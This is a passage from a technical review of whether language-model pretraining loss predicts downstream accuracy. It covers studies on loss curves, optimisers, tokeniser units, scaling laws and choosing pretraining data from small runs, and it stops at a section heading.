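Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the assumption on more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They trained Llama and Mamba models with up to about 420 million parameters from scratch, and also used published models with up to 20 billion. Llama is a transformer, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token, while Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary. Starting from Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, they changed the pretraining data, tokeniser, architecture, size, context length (how much text the model takes in at once) or optimiser settings, and kept the rest the same.

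Their target was the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, with the question as context. They used nine question sets, on subjects such as school science and everyday common sense. For any one training set-up, the checkpoints lie close to a curve:

$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on held-out text, the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses the set-up could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers. Each fit used 200 to 800 checkpoints. If the checkpoints stay on the same curve after a change of method, those with equal loss on text still have equal loss on the answers.

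Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the baseline's curve and each new curve from 0 to 2 bits per byte (a unit of loss that does not depend on the tokeniser). The area was 0.22 for changing the data, 0.02 for changing the architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings, and 0.01 for changing the tokeniser. Since the range is 2 wide, the average gap between the curves is half the area, or 0.11 for data and at most 0.01 for the other changes.

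Their results for single models give a better sense of scale. The table compares the largest Llama and Mamba models they trained, after about 8 billion tokens. The last column averages over five of the question sets.

| Pretraining data | Model | Loss on new text from the same corpus | Average loss on text from five corpora | Average loss on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
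| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

A team that chose its pretraining data by average loss would pick The Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages, and get a model that does much worse on the answers than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Llama and Mamba differ far less when trained on the same data. But on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on the answers is still 0.16 lower than Llama's, although Llama has the lower average loss on text. A smaller pair of models trained on FineWeb-Edu shows the same reversal.

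The target in this study is also easier to predict than accuracy. One Mamba model's loss on a set of hard science questions followed its curve closely, even though its accuracy never rose above chance. The correct answers had become more probable, but the wrong ones presumably had too.

The evidence on optimisers is narrow. It covers AdamW, the standard choice, with two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and two strengths of weight decay. Most runs with Adam, its predecessor, did not converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left them out. They also found that some published models fall off the expected curve, and suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. They cite earlier work which found that accuracy relates to perplexity in a markedly different way in models that gain layers during training.

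Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, asked whether loss keeps its meaning when a team runs short of fresh text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on a single corpus, Dolma-3. Some runs went through the text once and others repeated it, up to 64 times. A third group added paraphrases, which a small language model had written in the form of questions, mathematics, FAQs or tables. The fitted law for the loss is

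$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of fresh tokens and $D'$ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the worth of such a token relative to a fresh one, and it falls as the model grows and as the repeats pile up. After Qin and colleagues dropped 15 outliers from 356 runs, the typical error in the predicted loss was between 2% and 4%.

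Qin and colleagues then plotted the loss against accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense. Runs of every size and strategy fell on one curve, both for the average and for each test separately. On harder tests, such as school mathematics and programming, models this small score close to zero, so they replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct response and again found one curve. The accuracy plots go further than the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but Qin and colleagues judge the match by eye and do not report how far runs can deviate from the curve. All their runs used the same architecture and AdamW, so the result supports loss as a diagnostic when size or the handling of one corpus changes, but provides no evidence about a change of architecture or optimiser.

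### Equal loss, different ability

Loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss but different strengths. Suppose nine tenths of the held-out text is web pages and one tenth is mathematics. A model with a loss of 2.00 on the web pages and 1.00 on the mathematics averages 1.90. A model with losses of 2.02 and 0.82 also averages 1.90, but it is much better at mathematics.

Even models that make the same predictions can differ after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text generated from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196. Their models were masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. A 235-million-parameter transformer reached a loss of 3.204 with ordinary training. A second one reached 3.206 with an extra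 training objective designed to make it less useful later.

Liu and colleagues then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations. With the ordinary model, the classifier scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another. With the spoiled model, it scored 83.1% and 42.3%. With a lookup table of the exact probabilities, which has a perfect loss by construction, it scored only 71.2% and 39.7%.

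The reason, as the lookup table shows, is that loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, while later training builds on the representations inside it. Someone who used the two transformers without further training, on text of the same kind, would hardly notice a difference. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at nearly equal loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, and models kept improving with more training after the loss had stopped falling.

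Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. By their measure, the spoiled model was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one, and they proved that a common training algorithm moves towards flatter solutions once the loss reaches its minimum. This explanation may not hold beyond their experiments, because sharpness did poorly in the later tests on image classifiers. The differences were also largest close to the minimum possible loss, which models trained on real text do not reach.

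The method in *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produces a similar gap on real text. A pretraining corpus mixes many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own ideal set of model weights. Ordinary training finds weights that do well on average but may be far from all of these ideals. If the ideals are close together, the ideal weights for a new task are probably nearby too.

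For idealised, bowl-shaped losses they prove that

$$\text{expected loss on a new task} = \text{training loss} + \frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the spread of the ideals, $K$ the number of sources and $a$ the steepness of the bowls. With $a = 1$ and two sources, a spread of 8 adds 4 to the loss on a new task, and a spread of 2 adds only 1, even if the training loss is the same. The extra term shrinks as the number of sources grows, and real corpora often have more than fifty, so the formula illustrates the idea better than it predicts the size of the effect.

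Finding each source's ideal weights would take far too much computation. The Nexus method instead encourages the gradients of different batches of text to point in the same direction. Ordinary training calculates the gradients of several small batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. Nexus keeps a second copy of the model, which takes a short step after every small batch, so each gradient comes from slightly shifted weights. After the last batch, AdamW receives the copy's total displacement in place of the summed gradient, and the copy starts again from the main model. To a good approximation, this procedure minimises

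$$\gamma\sum_i L_i \;-\; \gamma^2\,\frac{K-1}{4K}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\nabla L_i,\nabla L_j)$$

where $K$ is now the number of small batches, $\gamma$ is the length of the short steps, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way. With a single batch per step the second term vanishes, and when Chen and colleagues tested that case the benefit vanished as well.

They trained models with about three billion parameters and tried four values of $\gamma$. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

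| Run | Loss on held-out text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

Over the first three values of $\gamma$, accuracy rises while the loss gets slightly worse. A team that tuned $\gamma$ by loss would choose 0.01 and lose two points of accuracy. Even the run with the worst loss in the table slightly outperforms AdamW.

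With $\gamma$ at 0.10, accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 32% to 40% on the harder MATH problems, but fell by 3.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains on single benchmarks are unstable. When Chen and colleagues used another learning-rate schedule, accuracy went from 60% to 59% on GSM8K and from 41.5% to 34.8% on a broad reasoning benchmark, although the average still rose from 41.0% to 43.4%. The loss on the benchmarks' own text changed more consistently, falling by about 0.03 under both schedules and again in a run with twice as many tokens, while the pretraining loss changed by at most 0.004. An average gain of two to four points therefore describes Nexus better than the 15-point gain on GSM8K.

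Replacing AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. When Chen and colleagues plotted the loss on benchmark text against the pretraining loss, the AdamW and Muon curves almost coincided, so lower loss still meant a better model after that change of optimiser. Loss was a less reliable guide when comparing Muon with AdamW plus Nexus, because Muon's loss was about 0.025 lower but its accuracy was also about one point lower. Adding Nexus to Muon slowed Muon down and gave a worse result than Nexus with AdamW.

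Optimisers also affect a model's internals in ways that the loss does not show. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) widened the feed-forward layers of small transformers and measured how many directions the activity in those layers effectively uses. For rare tokens, this number grew as the 0.44th power of the width under AdamW and as the 1.02th power under Muon, so doubling the width multiplied it by 1.36 and 2.03 respectively. With longer training, AdamW matched the perplexity of some versions of Dion, an optimiser related to Muon, but the internal difference remained. This difference is a reason to test the models on tasks, but it does not in itself show that loss is a poor measure of model quality. The overlapping AdamW and Muon curves suggest that it may have little effect on what a model can do.

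A lower loss can reliably indicate a better model in one set-up and still be a poor guide to which optimiser to use in another. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers on language models of 60 million to one billion parameters, with four architectures and context lengths from 256 to 32,000 tokens. No optimiser was best on every measure, and the rankings changed with scale, context length and domain. Optimisers that save memory by heavily compressing their stored statistics did very well with short contexts but much worse on more complex inputs. The family that includes Muon had considerable overhead per step but was the most robust across architectures and tasks, which implies that the other families' results depended more on the architecture. If a paper reports that a new optimiser reaches a lower loss on one architecture at one context length, readers have little basis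 for expecting the same ranking elsewhere.

### Losses in different units

All these comparisons require the losses to be in the same unit. Per-token loss and perplexity are not if the tokenisers differ, as in the earlier example of a passage that one tokeniser cuts into 100 tokens and another into 80. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, $B$:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

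If that passage is 400 bytes long, its negative log-likelihood of 200 comes to 0.72 bits per byte under both tokenisers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared tokenisers in this unit, so their finding that the tokeniser hardly matters does not apply to raw perplexity.

Bits per byte leaves some smaller distortions. A tokeniser could split the same text in several ways, but the standard calculation counts only one of them, so it slightly understates the text's probability. A context of 2,048 tokens also covers more text when the tokens are longer, so a model with longer tokens can use more of the preceding text to make each prediction.

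Changing the training task has a similar effect to changing the tokeniser. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. In some runs they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones. Prediction is harder from this damaged text, so the training losses are not comparable with those of ordinary runs. They therefore evaluated every model on undamaged held-out text. The ordinary model reached its best loss on that text, 4.015, after 16 passes and then got steadily worse as it memorised its data. The model trained on damaged text reached 3.841 after 28 passes.

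Diffusion language models are harder to compare by loss with ordinary ones. They learn to restore text that has been corrupted to varying degrees. An ordinary model gives the exact probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, but a diffusion model's training objective usually gives only an upper limit on its loss. If that limit is 3.2 and an ordinary model's loss is 3.1, the diffusion model could still have the lower loss.

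Researchers have therefore also used generative perplexity. They let the diffusion model write, and a separate, fixed language model scores the result. A low value means that the scoring model finds the text predictable, and text can be predictable because it is fluent or because it is monotonous. If the generator writes text $y$ with probability $q(y)$ and the scoring model gives it probability $p(y)$, the average score is

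$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the generator's output, so a generator can improve its score by writing less varied text. Suppose only four texts exist, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A generator that matches these probabilities averages 1.75 bits per text, a perplexity of 3.36. A generator that always writes the first text averages 1 bit, a perplexity of 2, so it scores better.

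Ordinary loss has the opposite tendency. It depends on the probability the model assigns to real text, so a model that could produce only one of the four texts would have an infinite loss as soon as another one appeared in the data.

Repetition within a passage also lowers generative perplexity. If a 100-token passage repeats one ten-token sentence, and the scoring model's loss is 4.0 per token the first time and 0.1 after that, the average loss is 0.49 and the perplexity is 1.6. Non-repetitive prose with a loss of 3.0 per token has a perplexity of 20. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, usually lowers perplexity too, without any change to the model's weights. Comparing models by generative perplexity means little unless their outputs are equally diverse, and readers can't check this unless the report includes a measure of diversity.

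### Eighteen finished models

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested loss on a much bigger change of method. They took 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and six post-training recipes. They measured each model's loss on ten million tokens of web text, then compared the ranking by loss with the ranking by accuracy on six hard benchmarks: two of competition mathematics, one of competitive programming and three of advanced academic questions.

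The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) averaged 0.36. It was lowest, at 0.25, on competitive programming, graduate-level science and one of the mathematics competitions, and highest, at 0.54, on a broad set of academic questions. With only 18 models, a single benchmark would show a correlation of at least 0.36 in either direction by chance about one time in seven. If the losses were measured per token, as is usual, differences between the model families' tokenisers will have added noise to the comparison.

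As an alternative, Patel and colleagues had each model read worked solutions to the benchmark problems. Three strong open models had written the solutions, and some of them were wrong. The model being tested writes nothing. At each token of a solution it gives its probabilities for the next token, and from these Patel and colleagues calculate ten quantities. They include the loss, the entropy, the rank of the solution's actual next token, and whether that token is among the model's top one, two, three or five guesses. They then average each quantity over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens or on tokens where the model is unsure. Ten quantities and eight weightings make 80 statistics, each of the form

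$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

with $m_t$ the quantity at token $t$ and $w_t$ its weight. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two are its top guess. Its plain top-guess accuracy is 2/3. If each token's weight is one minus its probability, the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and the accuracy drops to 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, because the hardest token now counts most.

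No single statistic worked well everywhere. Even when Patel and colleagues picked the best one after seeing all the results, its correlation averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across the benchmarks. A different statistic was best when they used very small models to choose pretraining data.

They therefore learned a combination of the statistics, fitting it on four benchmarks with a random 60% of the models and testing it on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks and for 20 random draws of models. A weighted sum of all 80 statistics reached an average correlation of 0.81, and a sum of only three reached 0.78. The best single statistic, chosen under the same rules, reached 0.54.

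The benchmarks in each test were new to the learned score, but most of the models were not, because Patel and colleagues evaluated it on all 18, including those used to fit it. The benchmarks also overlap in subject. If one mathematics competition is among the four known benchmarks and the other is among the two held out, a score fitted to rank models on the first will also rank them well on the second. For the same reason, ranking the models by their average accuracy on the four known benchmarks would be a strong baseline. The figure of 0.81 is good evidence that the solutions contain information that web text lacks, but weaker evidence that the same weights would correctly rank a new model from outside the six families tested.

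Measuring loss on more relevant text was not enough to make it a good predictor of model quality. Patel and colleagues also tried an existing method that measures loss on worked solutions and gives more weight to tokens to which the solution's author assigned higher probability. Its correlation was 0.33, no better than that of loss on web text.

In another test, Patel and colleagues fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, and used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The typical error over ten easier benchmarks was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for curves based on their own statistics. On one benchmark of everyday common sense, the loss curve fitted the early checkpoints very well, but its prediction was off by about nine points. Lower loss can therefore go with better accuracy throughout a run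 even when a curve fitted early in that run predicts later accuracy poorly.

### What the experiments held fixed

The results look contradictory until one compares what each group of researchers kept the same.

| Study | Pretraining data | Training after pretraining | What changed | Equal loss, equal ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Same, except in the data test | None | Architecture, size, tokeniser, settings | Nearly |
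| Qin and colleagues | One corpus | None | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Yes, by eye |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | A simple classifier | Training objective, size, duration | No |
| Chen and colleagues, on Nexus | Same | None | Optimiser | Yes for Muon, no for Nexus |
| Patel and colleagues | Different | Different | Almost everything | No |

The 18 reasoning models differ in their pretraining data, the one change that clearly moved the curve in the earlier experiments. They also differ in their later training, which may matter even more. Training on reasoning problems can greatly improve a model's mathematics while doing little for its predictions of web text, or making them worse. Two models that start from the same base can therefore have similar losses on web text and very different scores in a mathematics competition. No experiment here separates the effect of the data from that of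 the later training. But because both varied, the correlation of 0.36 does not conflict with the shared curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

Nexus is a more direct challenge, because the data were the same and there was no later training. The conflict is mostly one of scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found an average gap of 0.01 bits per byte for a change of architecture or settings, which is about 0.03 in ordinary per-token loss if a token covers about four and a half bytes. The gap for a change of data was more than ten times as large, at 0.11 bits per byte, or about 0.34 per token. Nexus lowered the loss on benchmark text by about 0.03 per token, which would have looked negligible on their curves, yet average accuracy rose by about three points.

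The Muon result gives a rough estimate of how large a difference in loss must be to show which model is better. With Muon, accuracy rose by 2.3 points while loss fell by 0.029. At that rate, the three-point gain from Nexus is equivalent to a fall in loss of about 0.04. When two optimisers train the same architecture on the same data, an effect like that of Nexus is far too small to outweigh a loss difference of 0.2, but it could easily outweigh one of 0.02, which is about the improvement that many papers on new optimisers report. The estimate rests on one model size and one set of benchmarks, so the threshold could be quite different for others.

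## Do small training runs predict large ones?

Research teams usually test ideas on small models because a full-size run for every idea would cost too much. They then assume that the method that does best on a small model will also do best on a large one. This makes scale the most common change of method. When teams scale up, they use a training diagnostic to predict which of two methods will do better or, which is harder, to forecast a number, such as the large model's accuracy on a particular task.

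### From size to loss to accuracy

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small runs and extend to larger ones. A downstream scaling law forecasts performance on tasks, usually in two steps. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start with the loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

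This is the law of Qin and colleagues without the repeated tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model size $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ became. The second step turns the loss into an error rate, the share of test questions the model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The other letters are fitted numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a predicted loss of 2.5 gives an error rate of 74%, and a loss of 2.3 gives 70%.

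Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 small models to find good configurations, then trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using runs that took 300 times less compute.

The second step needed larger runs. The researchers used 20 times less compute than the final run to predict the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks. The prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true value for the three corpora. Leaving the largest run out of the fit raised the 0.05% error to 10.6%.

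Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate. If the true rate is 30%, a prediction that is off by 80% misses by 24 percentage points. Averaging across tasks hides such misses because some of them cancel out. If predictions for 17 tasks are each typically off by 5 points, independently of one another, their average is typically off by only 1.2 points.

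### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to all 46 and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

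| Pattern | What happens to performance as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction along the way |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

Some of these failures probably reflect weak models, since a task too hard for every model tested can't show a trend. But choosing easier tasks does not remove the problem. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was one of the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues kept, and its pattern was still nonmonotonic.

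The pattern can also depend on the set-up. Ten of the tasks appear in DataDecide, another collection of models, trained on different corpora. Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 of its checkpoints and found a different trend on three of the ten tasks. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in DataDecide. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, improved as loss fell in both collections, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter differed. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in the models of Gadre and colleagues but none in DataDecide. DataDecide's checkpoints covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one, so BoolQ is weak evidence that the relation itself changed. CommonsenseQA is the clearest case, but the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answer choices.

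The relationship between loss and benchmark performance also depends on the validation text, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models pretrained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to performance on the HellaSwag benchmark. When they measured it on a collection of programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, but the C4 models looked better with code.

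Measuring a model's loss on different text changes the loss but not the model's accuracy. RedPajama contains a lot of code, so a fairly weak model trained on RedPajama can have the same loss on code as a much stronger one trained on C4. Comparing the two at equal loss then makes C4 look like the better corpus. So a claim that one corpus gives more ability for the same loss means little unless we know which text the loss was measured on.

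### Tuning the small models

In a later study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) defend small experiments. They argue that researchers fail to find scaling laws in small models because they tune the models too little. They fitted scaling laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried random hyperparameter configurations and kept the best. With four configurations per size the law was absent, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. It became visible with 64 and accurate with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the extrapolation error considerably, but the law was recognisable without this.

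Small models need this much tuning because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of $n$ random tries lands that close is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of good configurations. With four tries, the chance is 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. The small model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. A team that tries four configurations at every size will therefore probably leave its small models further from their best loss than its large ones, which distorts any curve through the points. The margin of 0.1 bits per character is also loose, at about ten times the average gap between architectures in the loss curves of the previous section.

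Lourie and colleagues used the placement of normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a stable range, as a case study. The original design put these layers after each block's output joins the main stream of data (post-norm), and later models put them before the block (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, which together used about as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. Across these sizes, post-norm was consistently harder to tune and pre-norm scaled better.

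Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share one value of $E$, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. With a shared value, pre-norm stayed ahead, but with separate values the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm because its advantage was clearest at sizes near the data and it was easier to tune. That is a sensible judgement, but they already knew the right answer, and someone in 2018 could have trusted the other extrapolation.

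The trouble with extrapolation is that small runs say little about $E$. Take two invented fits to the same small runs, with $s$ the size relative to the smallest model:

$$L_1 = 1.7 + 1.3\,s^{-0.20}, \qquad L_2 = 2.0 + 1.0\,s^{-0.27}$$

Both fits give 3.00 at $s=1$ and 2.74 at $s=3$. At $s=10$ they give 2.52 and 2.54, a difference that noise could easily hide. At $s=1{,}000$ they give 2.03 and 2.15. This gap of 0.13 is several times the 0.029 by which the Muon optimiser beat AdamW in the Nexus experiments, so a team could not use such fits to choose between optimisers at that scale. Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs, where independent fits, each to 128 runs at four small sizes, agreed near the data but diverged widely farther from it.

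This work fixes the first step of a downstream scaling law but does not change the 39% figure. Lourie and colleagues avoid the second step by relying on the finding that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have about equal ability. A method with lower loss is then better, even if nobody can predict how well it will do on a given task. They checked this finding for the two normalisation designs on a few easy tasks, where all the models followed a common trend. They also say the approach fails when the data change, so it cannot be used to choose a corpus.

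### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. They found that for a fixed number of tokens per parameter, accuracy $Q$ follows

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on training. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, every 32-fold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, so a model that starts at 50% would go to 71% and then to 84%.

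Their evidence comes from 130 training runs of models with up to 17 billion parameters, tested on 12 popular benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The typical error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison of methods, the error averaged over the benchmarks was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two-step methods.

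Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound. In one common version of the second step, accuracy is an S-shaped function of the loss:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

The curve is steepest at $L_0$, where its slope has magnitude $a|k|/4$. If the total possible rise in accuracy, $a$, is 0.75 and $|k|$ is 8, the slope is 1.5, so an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes an error of 3 points in accuracy. Any error in the shape of the S-curve adds to this.

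These results are much more encouraging than 39%, but they cover different cases. The 12 benchmarks include only tasks on which the models made clear progress, and the fits leave out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and they could fit only 8 of the 12 benchmarks. They also kept the training recipe fixed and stopped at the end of pretraining. A team can use the formula to predict what its current recipe would achieve with several times more compute, provided performance on the task has already begun to improve, but the formula has not yet been tested for comparing two recipes.

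### Choosing between corpora

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether small training runs can identify the better of two training corpora. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to about a billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The better corpus was the one that gave higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at the largest size. They scored each prediction method by its decision accuracy, the share of the 300 pairs of corpora for which it picks the better one.

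The simplest method was to rank the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters and assume that the order would hold for the large models. It ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly (a Kendall's tau of 0.6), and each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight versions of a scaling law, fitted to models of several sizes, did no better for the same compute. In principle they should have an advantage, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, but could not easily tell real crossings from noise. Predictions of the large models' accuracy from the basic version of the law were off by 3.1 points on average, which is too much to separate corpora that differ by a point or two.

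Success varied greatly by task. On the easier set of ARC science questions, even tiny models ranked the corpora well, while on BoolQ only the large runs themselves did much better than guessing. Small runs predict well on tasks where scores vary widely between corpora but little between repeat runs. On many tasks, replacing accuracy with the probability the small model gives to the correct answer widened the spread between corpora or made repeat runs more alike. This change raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests that were too hard for the small models, but made no difference on two mathematics tests.

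*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) offers some support at other scales. It fitted formulas to results from million-parameter models trained on 512 data mixtures, then tested the formulas on other mixtures with models of up to a billion parameters. A formula that just adds up the effect of each data source recovered most of the ordering of the mixtures.

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same value for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a team would tune the large run to its chosen corpus, so small runs should predict each corpus's best result after tuning. They compared two versions of one web corpus, the second with stricter removal of repeated text. A model with 125 million parameters had better loss and average accuracy on the first version at one learning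 rate, but did better on the second at a slightly higher rate.

Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. The loss on the validation text changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h$$

where $g$ measures how well the corpus's gradient agrees with that of the validation text, and $h$ measures the curvature along the step. Suppose corpus A has $g = 1$ and $h = 10$, and corpus B has $g = 0.8$ and $h = 4$. With $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0078. With $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B now looks better.

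Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a tiny learning rate, 10 to 100 times below the usual one. They tested this on 23 corpora, tuning the large models separately for each corpus. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With learning rates under 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. A team that ranked the corpora using standard small runs and tried only the top few could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. Training at a tiny learning rate mostly measures how closely a corpus resembles the validation text, so the choice of that text remains important, though the tiny rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the benchmarks they tried.

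Lourie and colleagues want small models tuned as thoroughly as possible, but their advice is for a different kind of comparison. They were comparing models on the same data, while Wang and colleagues were comparing datasets. Both studies find that the usual practice of doing one small run per option at a default setting is unreliable.

Some rankings change with model size even when measured carefully. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how many times a model should go through a scarce corpus of 100 million tokens mixed with ordinary web text. On a corpus of mathematical and scientific writing, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.10 lower with 8 passes than with 16. At 520 million, 8 passes gave a lower loss in all twelve paired runs, by about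 0.5, and needed half the training.

A simple formula describes the reversal. For $r$ passes and a model $n$ times as large as the 50-million-parameter one,

$$L = A_n + \frac{B}{\sqrt r} + P\,n\,r$$

The second term is the benefit of longer training, and the third is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of passes, $r^* = (B/2Pn)^{2/3}$, so a model eight times as large should make a quarter as many. The formula correctly predicts that larger models need fewer passes, but it can reduce the number too far. For the 520-million-parameter model it gave 4 passes, which did worse than 8.

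Wang and Kanamori had more success with a short list. On medical papers and court decisions, they used the loss curves of three small model sizes to pick three of seven repetition counts. The lists included the best of the seven at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on the medical papers and 2.49 on the court decisions. The test was small, with two corpora and two target sizes, but small runs don't have to be as accurate to produce a useful short list as to identify the single best count.

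### What 39% means for a choice between two methods

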